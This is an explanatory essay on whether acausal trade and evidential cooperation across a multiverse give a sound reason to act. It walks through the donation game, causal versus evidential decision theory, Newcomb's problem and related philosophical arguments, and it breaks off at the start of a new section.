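# Is acausal trade across a multiverse a sound basis for action?

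## What acausal trade is and the argument for acting on it

Acausal trade is cooperation for mutual benefit between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other, and so cannot enforce a bargain. Each does something the other would value because its own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and its proponents apply it mainly to a multiverse. They use that word broadly, for any reality large enough to hold many civilisations that can never interact, including a single infinite space. If their argument is sound, people on Earth have reason to put some effort into goals they do not share, for the benefit of agents they can never contact.

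### The donation game

A simple game illustrates most of the reasoning. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts it from a magazine column by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. A player who sends C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen but nothing to their own, while a player who sends D adds $5 to their own payoff. The game is played once, and everyone cares only about their own winnings. According to the letter, the organiser chose these twenty people because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

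Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if all twenty cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets the most, $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Standard game theory favours defecting because it earns a player $5 more however many others cooperate. If k of the others cooperate, cooperating yields 2k dollars and defecting yields 2k + 5. But if all twenty follow this reasoning, they get $5 each instead of the $38 each they would have got by cooperating.

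The comparison holds k fixed while the player's own choice varies, and among similar players that step is open to doubt. Let p be the probability that a given fellow player cooperates if one cooperates oneself, and q the probability that the same person cooperates if one defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 38p dollars, and defecting one of 5 + 38q. Cooperating is the better bet when

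38p > 5 + 38q, that is, when p − q > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

So sending C is the better choice if it raises the chance that each other player cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points. For example, a player who puts that chance at 60 per cent if they send C should send D unless they think the chance would be below roughly 47 per cent if they sent D.

The difference p − q is called a player's acausal influence over another player, although nothing the player does can affect the other. It measures how much more likely the player should think the other is to cooperate if the player cooperates than if the player does not. Both probabilities are degrees of belief, so they can differ even when a record of past games shows no statistical association. For example, if two copies of one person cooperate in every game they play, their choices show no correlation in the data because neither varies, yet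 each copy's choice is excellent evidence about the other's.

With nineteen exact copies deciding deterministically in identical surroundings, p would be 1 and q would be 0, so the choice would be between $38 and $5. Oesterheld then considers near-copies. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the letter in a different typeface. These differences don't affect how the players reason, so the influence stays high. It falls as the differences begin to affect their reasoning, and eventually drops below 13 points.

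### Causal and evidential reasoning

Two theories of rational choice disagree about this game. Causal decision theory (CDT) says that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. A postcard has no effect on what the others write on theirs, so a follower of CDT takes k as given and defects, even against exact copies. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that one performs it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. A follower of EDT compares 38p with 5 + 38q. She cooperates with near-copies but defects against nineteen people known to ridicule this reasoning, one of Oesterheld's cases, because her cooperating is no evidence that they will.

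Functional decision theory and updateless theories can also favour cooperation among similar players. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Under updateless theories, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning its present information. Nguyen and Aldred (2024) acknowledge in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that functional decision theory's support for cooperation is less certain than the theory's supporters would like. Oesterheld takes no side among the rivals to CDT, but concedes that CDT has more support among philosophers.

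Acausal influence also depends on what a player already knows. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has read the replies to such games for years and can predict them almost without error. As a player hands over a postcard marked C, the postal worker tells him that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice now provides almost no further evidence about what the others will do, so p and q become nearly equal and EDT favours D. All the players hear a similar forecast, so nearly all of them defect, and the group ends up far poorer than if the postal worker had kept quiet. A player with an updateless theory would still send C, because he would have planned to do so before reaching the post office. In the multiverse, we know almost nothing about the other players, and by the same logic this ignorance preserves acausal influence.

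### Superrationality

Hofstadter's original argument was bolder than the one about degrees of evidence. In his June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he argued from the idea that reasoning is universal. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Likewise, if there is a rational answer to the letter, all rational players will find it, so the only outcomes left to compare are everybody cooperating and everybody defecting. He used the term superrationality for the idea that similar reasoners in a one-shot dilemma should cooperate because they will reach the same answer.

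He tried it on twenty friends, with money from *Scientific American*. In his version, each player's letter counted as a separate move against each of the nineteen others. When two cooperators met, each received $3, and when two defectors met, each received $1. A defector who met a cooperator received $5, and the cooperator received nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected, while a lone defector would have earned $95. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

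Hofstadter was dismayed, and even more so because some of the cooperators had what he considered the wrong reasons. One did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh, who assumed that the others were going through the same mental process as he was. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate, calculated his earnings on that basis and defected. Buresh accepted that his own mind was evidence about the others, but he then treated his estimate as fixed, as though his final decision gave no further evidence about theirs. CDT and EDT disagree about whether that last step was a mistake. The results cannot settle the question, since every defector did earn more than every cooperator.

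The original payoffs were also much less favourable to cooperation than Oesterheld's. Against each opponent, C has an expected value of 3p and D has one of 5q + (1 − q), so C is the better choice only if p − q exceeds (1 + q)/3. That threshold is at least 33 percentage points, and it rises to 43 if about 30 per cent of the others would cooperate anyway. A follower of EDT who thought her friends only loosely similar to herself could therefore reasonably have defected.

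Oesterheld keeps Hofstadter's term "superrationality" but prefers to argue from similarity of decision-making, of which shared rationality is the limiting case. This suits his purpose because the players in Hofstadter's column learn from a letter that the others are rational, while we have no such assurance about the inhabitants of other galaxies.

### From twenty players to a multiverse

Oesterheld says explicitly that the argument seldom matters between people on Earth. We usually have plenty of other evidence about what our neighbours will do, so our own choices add little to it, and we can secure cooperation through ordinary means such as contracts and reputation. But we know almost nothing about how distant civilisations behave, and we cannot use contracts or reputation to secure their cooperation.

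For such civilisations to be in a situation like the donation game, each must be able to give the others something they want. They cannot send each other goods, but many goals are not tied to a place. Someone who wants there to be less suffering wants less of it everywhere, so an agent who relieves suffering in a remote region serves that person's goal, even though the person will never learn of it.

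Oesterheld's example has two such agents. The first cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a world where little of it remains. She can use her resources either to gain one more unit of what she values or to bring about a society whose members live happily, make interesting art and do science, which would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about those things. The second agent values art and other interesting things, and her world already has most of what could interest her. It also has many suffering creatures, including wild animals and people caught up in wars, whom she could help while giving up little of her own projects. Each agent faces diminishing returns on her own goal and could do a great deal for the other's.

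Suppose that the art lover's figures mirror those of the suffering reducer. Each gains 1 if both keep to their own causes and 100 if both switch. If only one switches, that one gains nothing and the other gains 101. This is the donation game for two players. By the same algebra, switching has the higher expected value when 100p > 1 + 100q, so an acausal influence of just over one percentage point is enough.

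Even one percentage point may be a lot to ask of two strangers in different parts of a multiverse. Oesterheld replies that there are very many strangers. Suppose 99.99 per cent of all agents have no correlation with us in this matter, but a billion agents remain. If our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators. Our efforts would also benefit many free riders, but that doesn't change the total.

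The large numbers need more care than this reply suggests, because they increase both the gains and the losses from cooperation. If the suffering reducer switches, that is evidence that art lovers will cooperate, but also that other suffering reducers will switch, each giving up a unit of suffering reduction. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models this as a game in which many players fall into types according to their values and circumstances. When the number of players is large, what an agent achieves in her own region is negligible compared with what everyone else does. A compromise then benefits a type if the gain from other types' cooperation is greater than the loss from its own members' cooperation, with each type's contribution weighted by how common the agent believes that type is among the other players.

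In the example, if the suffering reducer has equal influence over everyone who correlates with her, the condition is easy to meet because it requires only more than one correlated art lover for every hundred correlated suffering reducers. If her influence over agents who share her values is ten times as strong as her influence over art lovers, there must be more than one art lover for every ten suffering reducers. A bigger universe does not by itself improve these ratios, but it makes suitable partners likely to exist and makes the agent's own direct sacrifice a tiny part of the total.

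Oesterheld uses an idealised calculation to show how much cooperation the argument calls for. Suppose the choices of n agents correlate perfectly, and each agent can produce either an amount *b* of value by her own standards or an amount *B* for each of k others picked at random. If all choose the first option, each agent gets *b*. If all choose the second, each of the n acts has a k/n chance of benefiting any given agent, so she can expect n × (k/n) × *B* = k*B*. Cooperation is better whenever k*B* exceeds *b*. Even with a single beneficiary, an agent should help a stranger's cause whenever she can do so more efficiently than she can help her own, so her own goals get no priority. The result depends on perfect correlation and perfect symmetry, which Oesterheld calls unrealistic, but it shows why he thinks the idea matters a great deal to anyone who wants to do good with limited means. For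 the general case, he proposes that each cooperator, in her own region, pursue the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all their goals.

An agent who benefits the art lover can expect help from any cooperator, not from art lovers in particular. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a shorter introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk (the research group that also published Oesterheld's paper), describes the policy as helping whichever value system one is best placed to help, in the expectation that whoever is best placed to help one's own will do the same.

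### Similarity and mutual prediction

The cooperation described so far rests on similarity, because an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that agents who decide the same way also cooperate. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld earlier called it multiverse-wide superrationality.

Agents who cannot communicate can also cooperate if each models the other and cooperates only when it predicts cooperation in return. The parties to this kind of trade need not be alike. According to LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on an online forum that has hosted much of this discussion, they need not even know that the other exists, as long as each can assign some probability to there being a suitable partner. Predictability discourages cheating, because a partner who foresees that an agent will back out at the last moment will withhold cooperation.

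Many writers, including LessWrong and CLR, use "acausal trade" only for mutual prediction. Others use it more broadly to include ECL, and there is some dispute over how different the two mechanisms are. Nguyen and Aldred hold that they are typically distinct, because mutual prediction involves an exchange of favours, each conditional on the other, while ECL works through direct correlation. CLR also distinguishes them, because ECL doesn't require simulating other agents, since one's own decision already serves as the prediction of what similar reasoners will do. But CLR allows that ECL is arguably a special case of mutual prediction, and Oesterheld describes it as the case in which the agents' knowledge implies the correlation directly, without explicit modelling.

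A reader who commented on Nguyen and Aldred's text doubted that ECL avoids the need for modelling so easily. Suppose that a distant agent resembles me in everything except that I am reasoning about ECL and she is not. My reasoning may then destroy the resemblance. To rely on the correlation, I have to believe that it survives my taking it into account, which means considering how the other agent reasons about agents like me, and so on. Reaching a stable conclusion from this circular reasoning might look much like mutual prediction. A reply in the same discussion gave practical differences, for example that a party to mutual prediction wants to learn as much as possible about its partner, whereas in ECL such knowledge can do harm. The person who wrote the reply still admitted to real confusion about exactly how ECL and mutual prediction are related.

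The objection shows that general similarity is not enough. The agents must also reason similarly about ECL itself, which leaves fewer possible partners. ECL still differs from mutual prediction, in which my choice matters because the other agent has a model of me and acts on it. Under ECL, my choice can matter even if she has never considered anyone like me in particular, so long as the same sort of deliberation produces both our decisions. Mutual prediction therefore fails where the parties cannot model each other well enough, while ECL fails where the resemblance does not extend to agents with other goals. This difference is also why Oesterheld recommends ECL to humans now, while discussions of mutual prediction mostly concern superintelligent AI systems.

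### How the idea developed

Oesterheld traces the argument for cooperating with similar players to Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981, before Hofstadter named it and brought it to a wide readership in 1983. For two decades, most authors who took it up added little to it. The fullest treatment Oesterheld knew of was a chapter in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher called the idea subjunctive reciprocity and used it to justify apparently altruistic conduct. He saw that it applies even when the beneficiary cannot return the favour. The same book discusses the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality branches into many worlds, but Drescher did not connect the two ideas and considered only agents on Earth.

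A few later authors mentioned the combination in passing. Nick Bostrom remarked in 2014 that building AI systems in a way that enables trade with other civilisations might make those civilisations more likely to do the same. Oesterheld's 2017 paper, which grew out of a conversation with his colleague Lukas Gloor, was the first sustained treatment. It is about a hundred pages long and covers the decision theory, the likely values of distant agents and the practical consequences.

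Treutlein first wrote his model in 2018 and revised it heavily in 2023, by which time the name ECL had replaced the older one. Oesterheld had looked for one compromise that all cooperators would adopt. Treutlein instead treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem among parties who are uncertain of one another's values and circumstances and who never actually bargain. The most recent contribution, DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), is sceptical. It proposes a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. If that is right, the ratio in Treutlein's condition may count against cooperation.

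### The six premises

The argument for acting on ECL has six premises. The first three are meant to show that our choices give us a reason to consider distant agents at all, and the other three that this reason favours helping them. The argument from mutual prediction needs similar premises, except that the second is about accurate modelling instead of similarity.

1. There are very many agents beyond our reach. An infinite space would supply them, and so would several other hypotheses in cosmology. Without them the suffering reducer has no art lover to cooperate with.

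2. Our choices are evidence about some of theirs. An agent over whose decision we have acausal influence is a correlated agent. The premise allows that such agents are a tiny minority, but the evidence must hold up given everything else we know, as the case of the postal worker makes plain.

3. Such evidence is a reason to act. Followers of EDT accept this and followers of CDT reject it. One can grant the second premise in full and still deny this one, as Buresh in effect did.

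4. Some of the correlated agents have other values and care what happens here. If all of them shared our values, there would be no gains from trade to collect, and if none of them cared about our region, nothing we did could benefit them. CLR supports the first half of the premise by observing that people who agree about decision theory often disagree about values, and the other way round.

5. We can know well enough what they want and what counts as cooperating. In the donation game one of the two replies bears the label C. Real options carry no such label, and the art lover's tastes are known only because Oesterheld stipulated them. CLR's suggestion is to start from the values found on Earth, on the assumption that substantial parts of the multiverse resemble what we can observe.

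6. The expected gain exceeds the cost. The donation game requires an acausal influence of 13 percentage points and the two-world example just over one. In a populous multiverse the balance depends on how much each side can do for the other, and on how our influence over agents with different values compares with our influence over agents who share our own.

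## Whether a correlation without causation gives a reason to act

The suffering reducer might accept that art lovers exist in distant regions and that her switching would be evidence that they switch too, but still keep to her own cause. She could argue that learning something about what the art lovers will do gives her no influence over it.

Causalists hold that a correlation without causation gives no reason to act. Their main argument is dominance, the reasoning that favours defecting in the donation game. Whatever the art lover does, the suffering reducer ends up one unit better off by keeping to her own cause, and no signal from her can change the art lover's choice.

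The two decision theories differ here in a single term. Let s range over the states of the world that an act cannot affect, such as how many art lovers switch, and let v(a, s) be the value of act a in state s. A follower of CDT rates an act by

U(a) = Σ P(s) × v(a, s),

and a follower of EDT by

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × v(a, s).

The first formula uses the same probabilities for every act, so an act that is better in every state always ranks higher. In the second, the probabilities depend on the act, and an act that is better in every state can still rank lower because the bad states are more likely given that act. The third premise requires that the second formula, or another theory that agrees with it about similar agents, be the right guide.

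### The exact copy and Newcomb's problem

Evidentialists reply that exact copies cannot choose differently from one another, so none of them can get the $43 that a lone defector would. The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagines a universe whose other half contains his double. If he wants a bird killed in that half, he only has to throw a stone in his own, because his double will throw one too. He calls this "quasi-causing". He grants that it is not true causation, but holds that it is just as good for getting things done.

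A causalist agrees that the copies will match. After twenty of them have cooperated and collected $38 each, she will still say that any one of them would have had $5 more by defecting. The evidentialist finds this absurd, since no copy could have been the only one to defect. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), by David Lewis, a leading causalist, points out that the two rely on different conditionals. Evidentialists act on "if I cooperate, my copies cooperate", which is true, while causalists act on "if I had defected, they would have cooperated all the same".

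The best-known test of the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A being that makes very accurate predictions has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidentialists take one box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Causalists take both, because the million is already either there or not, and taking both gets them an extra $1,000 in either case.

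Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem and the dilemma between similar players are the same. Suppose that each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and that each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Each can then take or leave the thousand but cannot affect whether she gets the million. In Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction, but Lewis observed that the prediction need not come before the choice, and that nobody need actually make one. The million need only depend on a process whose outcome could serve as a prediction, such as running a replica of the agent through the same choice. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, but the most readily available one is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

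The replica can also be a poor one. By the same algebra as in the donation game, with declining in the place of cooperating, a follower of EDT should decline when

1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000q, that is, when p − q > 0.001.

An acausal influence of a tenth of a percentage point is therefore enough for the two theories to disagree. Lewis states the same threshold as an average reliability of 50.05 per cent.

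If Lewis is right, nobody can consistently cooperate with a copy and also take both boxes. Evidentialists welcome this because many people feel more certain that they should cooperate with a copy than they do about which boxes to take. Lewis instead concluded that one should take the thousand however alike the two prisoners are, and Leslie complained that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. The argument links the verdicts on the two problems but does not show which verdict is correct. The problems also still differ in practice, because the agent in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor is accurate, whereas a prisoner has to judge from resemblance alone how well her own choice predicts the other's.

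### Who ends up rich

One-boxers usually leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Evidentialists ask why causalists are not rich if two-boxing is rational. Lewis, a causalist, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. He argued that the million is already missing when they choose, because the predictor reserves it for people it expects to choose irrationally.

Lewis then asked whether evidentialists must accept this answer, and regretfully concluded that they need not. If a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT, people who believe him have excellent evidence that this choice comes with a million. That makes the choice rational under EDT, so the announcement contradicts itself. Nobody can therefore knowingly collect a large reward for choosing irrationally by evidentialist standards,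 although one-boxers do so by causalist standards. Lewis called this a standoff, because evidentialists can consistently go on treating wealth as a sign of good choosing and causalists can consistently go on denying it.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that evidentialists cannot use the argument because they end up poorer in some games. In his example, a chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces Up or Down. A demon has accurately predicted the chooser's whole strategy but has not seen the coin. The demon hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. The chooser's payoffs are as follows:

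| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone announces Up. On tails, the theories differ on what to announce. If the demon expects Up on tails as well, he learns nothing about the coin from hearing Up, so he guesses at random and Up is worth 34 on average. If he expects Down on tails, he knows the coin landed tails when he hears Down, so he guesses tails and the chooser gets 44. A follower of EDT compares 34 with 44 and announces Down. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

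Causalists disagree about games like this. Under the version of CDT that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends, the chooser also considers what each announcement would earn if the demon had predicted the other one. Up would then earn 40 and Down 22. Up has the higher total, 74 against 66, so she announces Up on tails too. The demon now learns nothing from her announcements, she sometimes collects the 400, and she averages 127.

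Weatherson uses the game to argue that comparing winnings favours different theories in different games, sometimes for reasons that neither theory takes into account. He does not present it as a case against EDT. If the 400 were replaced by a number below 60, the evidentialist would do better on average, yet that number does not affect either chooser's decision on tails. He exempts theories such as functional decision theory from the criticism. A supporter of ECL who chooses whole plans in advance could also still use the argument from riches, since the best plan in Weatherson's game is to announce Up every time. But the argument can show only which kind of agent it is better to be, and Lewis never disputed that one-boxers get the million.

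### Ahmed's two bets

Arif Ahmed, the main contemporary defender of EDT, gives an example that does not involve a predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he asks which of two bets an agent called Suzie should take if she accepts soft determinism. On this view, she is free to take either bet even though past causes already determine which one she will take. Both bets concern the proposition P that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

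| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot affect the past, so a causalist treats the truth of P as fixed, like the contents of a closed box. If x is Suzie's probability for P, Bet 1 is worth 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is therefore worth $9 more whatever x is. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she bets. Ahmed thinks she should obviously take Bet 2, and that CDT is therefore false.

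The causalist calculation gives weight to winning $10 on Bet 1 and losing $10 on Bet 2, both of which Suzie believes are impossible. Getting $43 by defecting alone against exact copies is impossible in the same way.

Several causal decision theorists have tried to justify the sensible bet in cases like this without abandoning their theory. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren tie the truth of certain counterfactuals to facts about the actual world, a change they regard as fairly conservative. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) offers an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga doubts that such repairs can fully succeed. He considers theories that rate an act by supposing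 that the agent performs it. His challenge, as Fusco puts it, is that no such theory can recommend both betting sensibly on the laws of nature and taking two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws.

Wolfgang Schwarz's commentary *Fixing the Past and the Laws* describes another response. Cian Dorr has argued that in a deterministic world the past depends counterfactually on the present, so if Suzie had chosen differently, the past would have been different. A version of CDT that uses such counterfactuals gives the answers Ahmed wants, but he objects that it relies on non-causal dependence. Accepting such dependence matters for acausal trade, because someone who lets the past depend on her choice in this way must explain why a copy's choice does not depend on it too.

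The example supports cooperation with strangers less than it supports cooperation with exact copies. P is true in every possible case where Suzie takes Bet 2 and false in every other, just as an exact copy cooperates whenever the original does. But if a distant agent is one percentage point likelier to cooperate if we do, all four combinations of that agent's choice and ours are possible. A causalist could therefore stop giving weight to impossible outcomes and still defect.

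### The money pump

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, and both think her predictions are 75 per cent reliable. Any box he buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing the money. He would be paying $1 for something worth 75 cents on average, so a follower of EDT buys neither.

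A follower of CDT uses the probabilities he had before choosing. Let *p₀*, *p₁* and *p₂* be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy nothing, the first box and the second box, respectively. The first box then contains money with probability *p₀* + *p₂*, and the second with probability *p₀* + *p₁*. These add up to 1 + *p₀*, so at least one of them is a half or more. He buys that box because it seems to be worth at least $1.50, but he regrets the purchase as soon as he has paid.

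A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday, after the prediction has been made, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

If the seller adjusts the sum in the boxes, she needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. A causalist might object that nobody could predict him even that well, but people are bad at being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. Tossing a coin doesn't help the buyer either if the seller can watch him and empties both boxes when he does so.

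Another reply is to choose plans instead of single acts. On Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday. Planning to buy nothing is better than paying 20 cents, so he never pays the fee and avoids the certain loss. He still loses on average in the version with a single decision, where there is no earlier plan to follow. It is also unclear when a plan should begin. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has a brain scan on Friday that the predictor uses, and faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. A commitment made on Thursday would have affected the scan, so on one natural reading the plan-based theory favours taking one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan and she takes both boxes, but such a trivial choice should not affect how many boxes she takes.

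A more cautious form of CDT does better. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He then buys neither box. Because this rule respects causal dominance, however, he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would defect in the donation game. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example "devastating" for orthodox CDT, but a causalist can adopt the cautious form and go on ignoring distant agents. The example therefore supports the third premise only indirectly, by weakening the standard version of its main rival.

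### Symptoms and reasons

Causalists accuse their opponents of mistaking symptoms for reasons to act. Oesterheld discusses an example from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 per cent of non-chewers. A second study finds that most chewers have a gene, CGTA, which makes people both inclined to chew gum and prone to abscesses. It reports these death rates.

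| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for everyone else. (The two studies are slightly inconsistent, because no mixture of 89 and 8 per cent gives 90, but the argument does not need exact figures.) Suppose that 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of non-chewers have the gene. Then about 85 per cent of chewers die young, against about 15 per cent of non-chewers. Someone who treats these figures as her own chances of dying young if she chews or does not chew will give up gum, even though chewing would lower her risk whether or not she has the gene.

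Philosophers call cases of this kind medical Newcomb problems. A causalist can argue that if EDT recommends the wrong choice about gum, it also recommends the wrong choice about distant agents, and for the same reason. Cooperating may be evidence that distant agents cooperate too, but it doesn't cause them to.

The usual answer is the tickle defence. The gene presumably makes people chew by giving them a craving, the "tickle". Once a person has noticed the craving, whether she then chews is no further evidence about her genes. If the craving puts her chance of having the gene at 95 per cent, she faces a risk of about 85 per cent with gum and nearly 95 per cent without it, so a follower of EDT chews. Oesterheld adds that the people in the study presumably did not know that gum protects the throat. If someone abstains because she has read the study and applied EDT to it, that reasoning explains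 her choice without the gene. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if one knows that the sprinkler has been on.

The defence works only if people can tell what is motivating them. If the gene worked through biases in their reasoning that they didn't notice, the choice to chew gum could itself still be evidence that they have the harmful gene, and EDT might then favour giving up gum.

A player in the donation game who notices that she is inclined to cooperate has already learned something about her copies' inclinations, so her final choice may add no further evidence about them. Buresh, who estimated the other players' choices from his own leanings and then defected, reasoned in much this way. An evidentialist can answer that a copy shares the whole deliberation, including its last step. If the player overrides her inclination, so does the copy. This answer is weaker for players who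 are merely similar, because they may share an inclination but act on it differently.

### When the similarity has a common cause

Oesterheld also replies that correlation between similar reasoners differs in kind from correlation through a gene. The CGTA gene influences both the decision and the throat. He argues that similar agents' decisions to cooperate have no common cause, and that the connection is closer to a logical one, because a decision procedure that leads to cooperation in one place does so wherever it runs. Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory build on this difference, and both favour chewing the gum and cooperating with one's copies.

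The claim is too strong as it stands. Exact copies have a common cause: the original person and whatever copied her. Much of the resemblance between twins who think alike comes from their genes and upbringing. If a common cause were enough to make a correlation a mere symptom, the copy dilemma would give no more reason to act than the gum case does, and evidentialists would lose their best example.

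A weaker distinction still holds between the two cases, based on whether the other event depends on where the shared reasoning leads. The copying explains why two people reason the same way, but each still makes her choice through that reasoning, so if it had led to D, both would have defected. The gene damages the throat by a separate route, and the agent would still have had it if her reasoning about gum had come out differently. Dependence on the reasoning is what matters, and it can exist even if something caused the two people to reason alike.

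This version answers the comparison with gum, but a causalist need not accept it as a reason for cooperating. When she asks what would have happened if she had defected, she imagines a different choice for herself but holds the copy's choice fixed. The distinction also has no role in plain EDT, which uses only the probability of each outcome given each act, regardless of what explains that probability.

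It is doubtful how much of the correlation with distant agents comes from shared reasoning. Suppose that evolution tends to produce trusting creatures, and that trusting creatures readily accept arguments for cooperation. One person's cooperating is then some evidence that distant agents cooperate too, but only because it is evidence that she is trusting, much as chewing gum is evidence of having the gene. She could notice that she is trusting before she decides, and her decision would then add little evidence. A follower of EDT should count only what it adds. How much that is depends on whether two very different minds can count as going through the same reasoning, and there may be no fact of the matter about that.

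### How philosophers divide

Nozick found that almost everyone he asked about Newcomb's problem thought the answer was perfectly obvious, but they divided almost evenly on what it was, "with people thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that in the latest large survey of professional philosophers, from 2020, 39 per cent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 31 per cent gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

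Specialists lean much further towards CDT. The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 per cent of the 48 decision theorists surveyed favoured taking two boxes and 21 per cent favoured taking one. It calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". The sample is small, and people who find causalist reasoning natural may be more likely to enter the field. Even so, the people who know these arguments best mostly reject the third premise, at least in Newcomb's problem.

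The survey did not ask about copies. If Lewis is right that the two problems are the same, the answers should apply to copies too, but Oesterheld notes that some writers find the evidentialist intuition stronger in problems of cooperation. A fifth of the specialists is also too large a minority for near-certainty in CDT to be justified, which raises the question of whether someone who doubts EDT should sometimes act on it anyway.

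### What a causalist can accept

A convinced causalist can still arrange to cooperate with her copies if she acts early enough. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a perfect predictor called Omega tells her one morning that it will copy her overnight and that she and the copies will play the donation game the next day, for a thousand times the usual stakes. It leaves her a book on using self-hypnosis to commit to any action. She doesn't care about the copies' winnings. If she does nothing, all twenty players will defect and she will get $5,000. If she hypnotises herself into cooperating that day, they will all cooperate and she will get $38,000. Her commitment causes the copies to cooperate, because Omega makes them after she has hypnotised herself.

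She could also make one general commitment to cooperate with any future copies of herself. But that commitment would not extend to agents whose reasoning does not descend from hers. No resolution made on Earth affects a civilisation in another galaxy, so the suffering reducer still has no causal reason to help the art lover.

The Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics would give a causalist many more partners. On this view the universe constantly splits into branches where near-copies of each person go on living, so someone who commits herself today affects a huge number of later versions of herself. Oesterheld suggests that this gives causalists a weaker form of ECL. He points out that a person also has an ordinary causal reason to commit her self of tomorrow and her self of thirty years from now to cooperate with each other.

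The partners in this scheme start out with the same goals, so at first they have little to trade. They could gain more as their lives diverge, for example if one version of the suffering reducer came to care mainly about art. She would also have to care about branches she will never see and be able to bind her later selves. Oesterheld and Conitzer are certain that there are some courses of action to which humans cannot commit themselves.

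## Whether it is rational to act on an influence no one can observe

Suppose the suffering reducer accepts EDT and switches to promoting art. She will never meet the distant art lovers or learn whether any of them switched too. A critic might call her reason for acting unverifiable on four separate grounds. She cannot observe whether her partners exist or whether their decisions correlate with hers, though astronomy bears on the first question and psychology on the second. She also cannot observe whether they cooperated. Finally, no observation can show that EDT is the right rule, so the case for it has to rest on argument.

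### Whether the partners exist

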